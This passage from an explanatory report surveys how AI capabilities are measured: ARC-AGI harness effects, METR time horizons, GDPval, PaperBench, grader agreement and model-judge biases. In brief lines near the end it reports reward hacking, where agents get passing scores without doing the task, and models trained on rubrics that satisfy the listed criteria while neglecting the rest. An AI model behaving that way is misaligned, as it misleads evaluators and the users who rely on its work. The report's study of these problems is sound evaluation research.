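The researchers also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer when using the rule another way, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. This low figure mostly follows from the definitions, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of wrong answers is more informative. By the study's counts, models that had written a correct program still failed to make a valid new example 16% of the time and failed to work backward 10% of the time. Those are noticeable failure rates for rules the models had expressed exactly, though the models were mostly on low reasoning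 settings.

On the new puzzles, no model passed all five uses more than 8% of the time. The models may have done poorly because they had never practiced on these puzzles, but the researchers also think the puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. They tried each puzzle on two or three members of their own team and kept it if at least one solved it. Without proper human testing, we can't tell how much of the drop in scores comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

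### What a model remembers between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. OpenAI investigated and attributed much of the low score to the harness, the official software that runs the model on the games. Unlike a human player, who remembers her earlier reasoning, a language model has only what the harness sends with each request. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves, the screens and the model's brief visible replies. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest turns.

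OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old turns instead of dropping them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize tested it with a Standard harness, in which the model must use its visible replies to record anything it will need later, and with a Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Adapter. Its best score with the Adapter, 99.9%, came at a lower setting. Across settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but was at least 96.7% with the Adapter, even with reasoning turned off.

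Oddly, GPT-6 did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI and ARC Prize changed several things at once. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate them by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games with four versions of the harness:

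| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Private reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarizing old turns accounted for most of the improvement, and Gemini did fairly well without its private reasoning as long as the prompt included an invitation to take notes. However, the experiment had only one counted run for each game and harness, and results varied widely between runs. Two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to help. The table is therefore good evidence that memory matters, but weak evidence of how much each component contributes.

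A simpler test by Lencevicius shows the mechanism more clearly. A small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had to use a fact it saw much earlier in a task. After the harness dropped the fact, the model succeeded in all 200 trials if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it succeeded in 15 of 200 (7.5%), about what guessing among the ten options would give. Inviting it to take notes raised its success rate only to 28.5%. The model usually didn't write the fact down, but in the 21.5% of trials where its notes contained the fact, it always used it correctly.

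### How the model sees the screen

How a harness presents a game can matter as much as what information it stores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared nine ways of describing the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored a model's understanding out of 28, with points for identifying elements such as the player's character, the goal and the hazards. The model scored 3 when given a long list of coordinates and 25 when given the best description, which was much shorter. The paper concludes that models run out of moves mainly because they misread the game rather than because they plan badly.

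That conclusion is too strong for a test of two opening screens. One of the better descriptions also labelled objects with their possible roles. This gave the player part of the solution, because much of the puzzle in these games is finding out which object is a hazard.

Images can raise a model's score as well as lower it. *VISTA* (2026) changed the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up one step at a time and reached 47.3% after letting the model see images. The paper notes that images leave more of the model's limited memory free for reasoning. Images had caused accuracy to collapse in the ConceptARC experiment, but those models were older and had to draw an exact grid, whereas a model playing a game only has to choose its next move.

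### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize originally argued for giving models as little help as possible, mainly because it worried that a harness can contain its designers' solution to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The harness had supplied a strategy that suited only some games, so the higher score was weak evidence that the model could deal with new ones.

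The problem has grown as harnesses have improved. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. The harness prompted the model to build a working model of each game and gave it a memory system and the ability to run code. Even replacing the memory system with plain text files lowered the older GPT-5.5's score from 50.2% to 38.4%. These results show what a model and its harness can do together, but they are poor evidence of what either would do on unfamiliar tasks, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness.

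OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no advice about games. The company argues that they are also the fair ones, since it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and customers use them that way, so removing that reasoning tests a model in a condition it wasn't designed for.

Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but said general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

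The Standard harness is still defensible. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. The model receives all the information it needs and can record anything. Deciding what to record is a skill that people depend on in long projects.

Keeping good notes is a different skill from finding hidden rules. The human players, unlike a model on the Standard harness, kept their thoughts between moves. A low Standard score combined with a high Adapter score therefore suggests that the model can work out the games but keeps poor notes. The Adapter is the better test of whether a model can discover unfamiliar rules, while the Standard harness is more useful for comparing how models from different companies cope with the same limited memory. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the Standard score that GPT-6 couldn't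 infer the rules, or from the Adapter score that it could manage its own notes.

### What the replays showed

In spring 2026, the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why. The reviewers wrote out a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare it with the model's reasoning. People then checked the findings.

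The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should aim the container and then pour to copy a target picture.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. In other cases, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, acting on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong but happened to work on that level. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and Opus never recovered.

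The last example shows why early success in a game is weak evidence that a model has found the rules. A model can likewise get a right answer on ConceptARC by using the wrong rule. Although the two models had similar scores, they failed in different ways. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others.

ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models' reasoning. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that the harness caused some of them by deleting the models' reasoning after every move. Without a record of why it chose an idea, a model may well keep reconsidering it, as GPT-5.5 did. The GPT-5.5 recordings also came from a special mode that prompted the model for fuller explanations, so they may not show how it played in the scored games.

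The three failure types no longer describe what the best models can't do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra reduced each game to a compact set of symbolic rules, with its own shorthand for objects and plans. When it could run code, it wrote small programs to track the game and checked their predictions against what happened. Earlier models had failed to do almost exactly this. The failure types are still a useful checklist when a new model does badly.

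### From hidden rules to open-ended work

Experiments like these make an abstraction score easier to interpret because they can show that a high score partly reflects shortcuts or practice, or that a low one reflects weak visual perception or memory. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends using ARC in this way, as a diagnostic of whether a model's abstractions still work after controlled changes to a task, and not as a definition of reasoning.

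These experiments are much less informative about open-ended work, because they depend on somebody knowing the intended rule. The ConceptARC researchers could call a rule unintended because the puzzle's designer had written down the intended one. A research report or a client's tax problem has no equivalent. A good adviser may approach the case in a way nobody anticipated, and that approach may be the best thing about the work.

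*PotARCin* comes closest to bridging this gap. In its task, a model makes up a new example of a puzzle's rule, and a program checks the result. Many answers are acceptable, as in open-ended work, but the rule is the same as in the standard puzzle. On the public puzzles, the five models averaged 76% on making new examples and 79% on the standard answer, so allowing many answers does not, on its own, seem to make a task much harder for them.

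However, the researchers noticed that models often produced the simplest valid example they could. The program gave these examples full credit because it checked only whether they obeyed the rule. A teacher looking for an example that would help a student might have rejected them. Much of the difficulty in professional work lies in judging what would help, and a model that does the minimum can satisfy every explicit requirement and still do a poor job. To find out whether a model that infers hidden rules would have noticed the deadline that Anna's tax agent left out, a researcher has to give it work like Anna's and decide how to grade the result.

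## How open-ended tests are built, graded and checked

To test a model on work like Anna's tax case, an evaluator has to find realistic tasks, decide what the model must hand in, judge the result and find out how well people do. Four well-known tests handle these problems differently. METR times skilled people on software tasks and uses programs to check what AI agents produce. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. OpenAI's PaperBench grades attempts to replicate research papers against long rubrics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of math problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

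| | Source of the tasks | What the system hands in | Grader | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, mostly written for testing | Code or an answer | A program, with human checks for cheating | The time skilled people need |
| GDPval | Professionals' own past work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files | Professionals in the same occupation | One professional's version of the same work |
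| PaperBench | Recent machine learning papers | Code that reproduces the paper's experiments | A language model with a rubric | Researchers' attempts at a few of the papers |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Unsolved research questions | A solution in a form that a program can check | A program | Mathematicians' failed attempts |

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Their 170 tasks take people from one second to about 30 hours. For example, picking out a shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. People and agents can reach the result any way they like, and a program scores it. Most of the people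 had several years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is.

An agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the fall:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is 50%. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and its curve showed an 80% chance of success at about 15 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 1.01, so p for a four-hour task is 1 / (1 + (240 / 59)^1.01), or about 20%. With β this close to 1, doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success, from 1:1 at one hour to 1:2 at two hours and 1:4 at four.

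A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon can be more or less likely to succeed on a particular two-hour task, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

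Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed these tasks because its old ones could no longer measure the best models. In May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On coding and optimization tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

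The November update also includes work that no program can score. In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, which they still do worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on those tasks to remain hard to establish.

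### How firm the hours are

Hours are easier to understand than points on a benchmark, but they are less exact than they look. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's previous suite. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of these tasks and used experts' estimates instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

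Counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, and two others give up after 12. Under METR's method, this would count as a six-hour task because only the two who finished are included. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

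An opposite problem is that METR's testers start without the background that an employee has. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task in METR's suite therefore takes a new freelancer two hours, but may take an insider much less.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time stays the same even if every horizon is 40% too short. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, for example if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

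METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. After controlling for task length, each extra feature lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is METR's best evidence that its trend doesn't apply only to tidy work. This evidence doesn't cover work as messy as writing a research paper, because the suite contained no tasks that messy.

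An automatic check can also pass work that a client would reject. In an August 2025 follow-up study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, because of faults such as missing documentation and inadequate tests.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects clear-cut tasks, so time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam's evidence is that, at 80% reliability, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for work inside the company. The comparison is shaky because Naam inferred the METR-scale horizons from an index of general capability, and METR didn't measure them. If OpenAI's figures are based on how long tasks take employees who know the code, much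 of the gap could also come from the difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors' and maintainers' times.

### Professional work compared blind

GDPval does not check answers automatically. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, and the answer might be a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

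Another professional in the same occupation then compares unlabeled human and AI versions and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

This design doesn't require anyone to define good work in advance, so a grader can reward an approach nobody foresaw if it is recognizably better than the alternative. But the score reflects little of how much better or worse the work was, because a slightly weaker memo and a disastrous one both count as a loss. The comparison also depends on one person's version of the work, which may not be that person's best.

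The requests in GDPval are more complete than many that professionals receive. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them so that the model had to work out more of the context. GDPval leaves the answer open but largely specifies the problem, so it is a weak test of whether a model would have noticed Anna's deadline.

Because professional graders are slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to predict their choices. Its predictions matched the graders' choices 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

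### Rubrics for research

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference from scratch. The agents could search the web but not use the original authors' code. Those authors helped write the grading rubrics, which divide the 20 tasks into 8,316 separate requirements. Some check whether the code implements part of the method, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

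The requirements form a tree. A grader marks each requirement at the end of a branch as met or not met, and the score at each branching point is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The final score therefore depends partly on what the rubric's writers value. Suppose a rubric gives the method a weight of 2 and the results a weight of 1. An agent that meets three of four equally weighted method requirements but reproduces none of the results scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 50%. If the weights were reversed, it would score 25%.

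The best agent in the original study, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. The o1 agent led early on, and the people overtook it after about a day. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that comparing people and AI at a single time limit can mislead, because a shorter limit would have reversed the ranking.

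Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so PaperBench uses a language model as the grader, at about $66 per paper. Starace and colleagues checked this approach by comparing the model's marks with an expert's. The best grader had an F1 score of 0.83, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A score of 1 would mean no errors.

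Newer tests apply rubrics to less structured work. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), from Scale AI, uses more than 2,500 expert-written criteria to grade reports by research agents, and the best agents at the time met fewer than 68% of them. Legal work has proved harder. On a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November, according to Todd (2026) in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*.

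Expert judgement can also serve as an answer key. Todd describes LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely the models' scores match the experts'. Extrapolating the trend since 2023, Todd expects models to reach parity with experts in the first half of 2028. This design makes judgement easy to test, but it gives a model no credit for being right where the experts are wrong. It also tests whether a model can recognize a good argument, which is easier than thinking of one.

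### Open problems and checked proofs

Mathematics has many questions that are hard to answer but whose answers are easy to check. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with one line:

*27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵*

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides of 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) explains that Epoch AI looks for open problems of this type, where a program can evaluate a proposed solution. The solver can use any method, and the result doesn't depend on taste.

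A computer can also check a full proof. A mathematician writes the statement in a formal language such as Lean, the model supplies a proof, and a small program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof can be long, ugly or unusual and still pass. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant. If it leaves out a condition, a model may prove something trivial, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

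*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also uses checked proofs, but to find where models' reasoning goes wrong. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, consists of logic problems that need no mathematical knowledge, many of which models can already solve. The checker overlooks minor slips in notation and reports the first real error. The tests revealed two problems that grading only final answers would have missed. Models often had a sound plan for a proof but failed on the details, and they wrote invalid steps that they could recognize as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation.

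Solving an open problem is strong evidence of ability, but a list of solved problems makes a poor scale. The problems vary in difficulty, since some have defeated generations of mathematicians and others have had little attention. A model may solve one by massive search, as Lander and Parkin did with a computer. Later models can learn a published solution, so evaluators can't reuse the problem to compare them fairly. And when a developer announces a proof, as OpenAI did with the cycle double cover conjecture, outsiders may not know how many other problems the model attempted. Evaluators can avoid this last difficulty by giving every model the same fixed list. Epoch AI regards each problem as a valuable case study, even where the percentage solved would mean little.

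Optimization problems offer a finer scale. In AlgoTune, for example, models try to make numerical programs run faster. They can use any method, speed is easy to measure, and scores can keep rising past the best human result. Todd cites a similar test of "research taste", in which models design experiments to improve another AI system. A model with better judgement needs fewer experiments and so uses less computing power. This gives a numerical measure of a quality that experts might argue about, but only when somebody has already decided what to improve.

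### How far graders agree

Where no program can check the work, the score depends on a person or a model, and other graders might disagree. Raw agreement can be misleading because graders who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The machine learning conference NeurIPS provided a good test in 2021, when it sent 882 submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Scaled to 100 papers and rounded, the results look like this:

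| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 11 | 12 |
| First committee rejects | 11 | 66 |

The committees agree on 77 of the 100 papers. The first accepts 23% and the second 22%. By chance, both would accept 0.23 × 0.22, or 5%, and both would reject 0.77 × 0.78, or 60%. Chance agreement is about 65%, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.34. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

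Epoch AI suggests that evaluators judge AI work in the ways people already judge each other's, such as through conference awards, law reviews and short-story contests. It cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions. That went smoothly because the Olympiad had refined its marking over decades and its problems have definite solutions. Conferences have also reviewed papers for decades, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, so evaluators would have to submit many papers, which conferences might not welcome.

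Some of GDPval's 71% agreement between professionals would also be expected by chance. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be 0.42 for two professionals and 0.32 for a professional and the automated grader. These figures are rough because GDPval does allow ties.

Random disagreement between graders distorts an average less than it distorts a single verdict, but it still has an effect. Suppose each grader picks the better piece of work 82% of the time and errs at random. Two such graders would agree about 70% of the time, close to GDPval's figure. A model whose work was truly better on 90% of tasks would then win only 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18, or about 76%, of its comparisons. Noisy grading pulls every win rate toward 50%, which makes the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is, but it doesn't change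 their order if there are enough tasks.

That calculation assumes that one version really is better. Two professionals may disagree because one values brevity and the other thoroughness. In that case, more graders will show the range of opinion but not which version is better. An evaluator can still report what share of clients would prefer the AI's work, which may be all a buyer wants to know.

### What sways a model judge

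Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of their clear preferences between chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. On GDPval, the automated grader did worse than a second professional. Chatbot answers are much shorter than a day's professional work, and a judge can read them in one go, so good results in grading them may not carry over to longer work.

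High agreement can also hide bias. A model judge repeats the same biases on every task, whereas a human grader's errors may cancel out over many tasks. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers in both orders, and its verdicts were consistent only about 65% of the time. Counting a win only if both verdicts match removes most of this error. Zheng and colleagues also padded answers with reworded copies of list items, which fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

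Length affects scores even without a trick. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose, and had a model judge compare the results with the same model's normal answers. The win rate was 23% for concise answers and 64% for verbose ones. They then used a statistical model to estimate what the verdicts would have been if both answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to 42% to 52%. But if a longer report is better because it contains more useful analysis, adjusting for length may remove some of the credit it deserves.

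Models may also favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to recognize text they had written. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. Most of these studies used judges from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the biases are out of date, but Hong found in November 2026 that models still preferred their own output to better human work. A company that grades its model with a related model may therefore inflate the score, so a panel of judges from different companies is a sensible precaution.

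Human graders have biases too. Even when answers are unlabeled, a professional may recognize a chatbot's style and mark it down, or may be impressed by neat formatting and miss an error in the figures.

Rubrics help with some of these problems, because a grader who has to decide whether a letter gives the correct date has less room for taste. But a rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. Suppose Anna's case is graded on ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is mentioning the August 2027 deadline. The agent that left it out could still score 90%. If the deadline counted five times as much as each of the others, the agent would score 9/14, or 64%. If the rubric's writer had missed the deadline too, the agent would score 100%. A brilliant suggestion that the rubric doesn't cover would earn nothing.

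A rubric's gaps matter more when developers train models against it, because the models learn to satisfy the listed criteria and may neglect the rest. Programs that score results have similar gaps. METR searches its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs, so even METR's automatic scores depend partly on human judgement.

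### Few tasks and wide error bars

Realistic tasks take a lot of human time. If two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, the human comparison takes 3,200 hours, not counting the time needed to write rubrics and test models. Evaluators therefore tend to have few long tasks, so the results depend heavily on which ones they chose.

On a pass-or-fail test with 40 tasks, a model that passes half has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. With 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set, the margin for a similar score would be about 7 points, and with 1,320 it would be under 3. If GPT-5's pattern on METR's two-hour tasks is typical, two thirds of the variation comes from which tasks the test contains and a third from luck on a particular run, so even unlimited runs on the same 40 tasks would narrow the margin only to about 13 points. Human testing also requires many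 tasks, and Shavelson and colleagues needed up to 35 to get dependable scores.

Time horizon estimates are even less certain when a model can do nearly every task in the suite. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had very few long tasks and had more often guessed how long those tasks took people. The upper limit is so high because the model failed too few tasks for METR to tell at what length it would start to fail.

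Defenders of these tests reply that comparisons between models are more precise than the separate scores. Two models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. At that correlation, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about half what it would be if they had attempted different tasks. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon.

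They can also point out that precision matters little if a test measures the wrong thing. An employer may learn more from 40 realistic projects with a 15-point margin of error than from thousands of quiz questions with a one-point margin. This is a good reply when the test's tasks resemble the employer's own work, but it is weaker when the score is supposed to represent general intelligence, because 40 projects can cover only a small part of what people do.

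### Reasoning or knowledge

A good result on professional work may come from reasoning, knowledge or both, and the score doesn't separate them. In an example from the ProofGrid paper, a model has to say whether two colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match. A model that knows the relevant theorem only has to look for a loop with an odd number of points, while one that doesn't has to work the answer out, yet both may give the same reply.

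ProofGrid therefore removed the subject matter, and the rankings changed. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest, slightly more than o3. On one set of ProofGrid's proof-writing problems, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Unfamiliar notation might account for some of the difference, but the result shows that models with similar scores on knowledge-rich problems can have quite different abilities.

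Professional tests have to include knowledge of the profession. Their defenders accept this because a lawyer needs to know the law as well as reason well. Todd adds that "verifiable" and "unverifiable" tasks differ only in degree, and that models are improving rapidly at both. On this view, testers should respond to the difficulty of grading open-ended work by spending more on grading, not by using puzzles instead. Todd's examples support the claim of broad progress, though some, such as sales of partly AI-generated books, are a poor guide to ability. Higher test scores also don't show whether the models improved by reasoning better or by knowing more.

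Epoch AI favours more testing of real work but still sees a role for reasoning tests, because evaluators will want to know why systems fail at that work. One possible cause is that a system can't reason through the problems that come up. In Anna's case, an evaluator could give the agent the text of the tax rule and ask only for the last date on which she would qualify. If the agent got the date right, it had the reasoning and knowledge it needed, and its mistake was failing to recognise that the date mattered to her.

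## Whether scores on different tests move together across models

An evaluator can learn why one agent failed at one job by giving it simpler versions of the same problem. But researchers have to compare many models on many tests to find out whether puzzle tests and tests of real work provide different information about models in general.

Several researchers published analyses of this kind in 2026. They agree that scores on most AI benchmarks rise and fall together, but disagree on how many abilities explain them. Their results bear only indirectly on puzzles like ARC's, because most of their data come from exams, coding tests and agent tasks.

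### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis for human tests. When AI researchers use it, the models are the test-takers and each benchmark usually counts as one test. The researchers make a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks (66 pairs for twelve benchmarks). They then look for a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would produce roughly the same correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores vary with that factor.

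The hard part is deciding how many factors to keep. The usual guide is a factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the factor accounts for, where one unit is the variation in a single benchmark. The eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks add up to 12, so a factor with an eigenvalue of 9 accounts for 75% of the total variation. A simple rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to discard any factor with an eigenvalue below 1, because it accounts for less variation than a single benchmark.

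Even random scores produce some eigenvalues above 1, because some columns will correlate by chance. Many researchers therefore prefer parallel analysis. They generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than at least 95% of the random ones in the same position.

### What each answer would look like

Suppose researchers test two abilities, finding hidden rules and judging what a client needs, in two formats each. They test rule-finding with a grid puzzle that has an answer key and a written report on the pattern in unfamiliar data. They test client judgement with multiple-choice questions about which issues an adviser should raise and a memo that experts grade. All the figures below are invented.

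| Pair of tests | Both needed | Redundant | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two largest eigenvalues | 2.2 and 1.2 | 3.45 and 0.25 | 2.2 and 1.2 |

In the "both needed" column, tests agree when they share an ability, even if their formats differ. This combination of convergent and discriminant evidence would support two separate scores. In the "redundant" column, all four tests rank the models in much the same order. In the "format only" column, tests agree when they share a format, either picking from fixed answers or writing a report, so the second factor is a method effect.

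The grid puzzle and the client memo test different abilities in different formats. Their correlation is 0.20 in two of the columns, which also have identical eigenvalues. A researcher with only grid puzzles and memos would find a weak correlation but couldn't tell whether it was weak because the abilities differ or because the formats do. To solve this problem, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure each ability with each method.

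### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that itself runs every model through the same tests. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu chose.

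Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), and two tests in which an agent deals with simulated customers. Only GDPval requires a judge to compare pieces of work. The other eight benchmarks cover science questions, general knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

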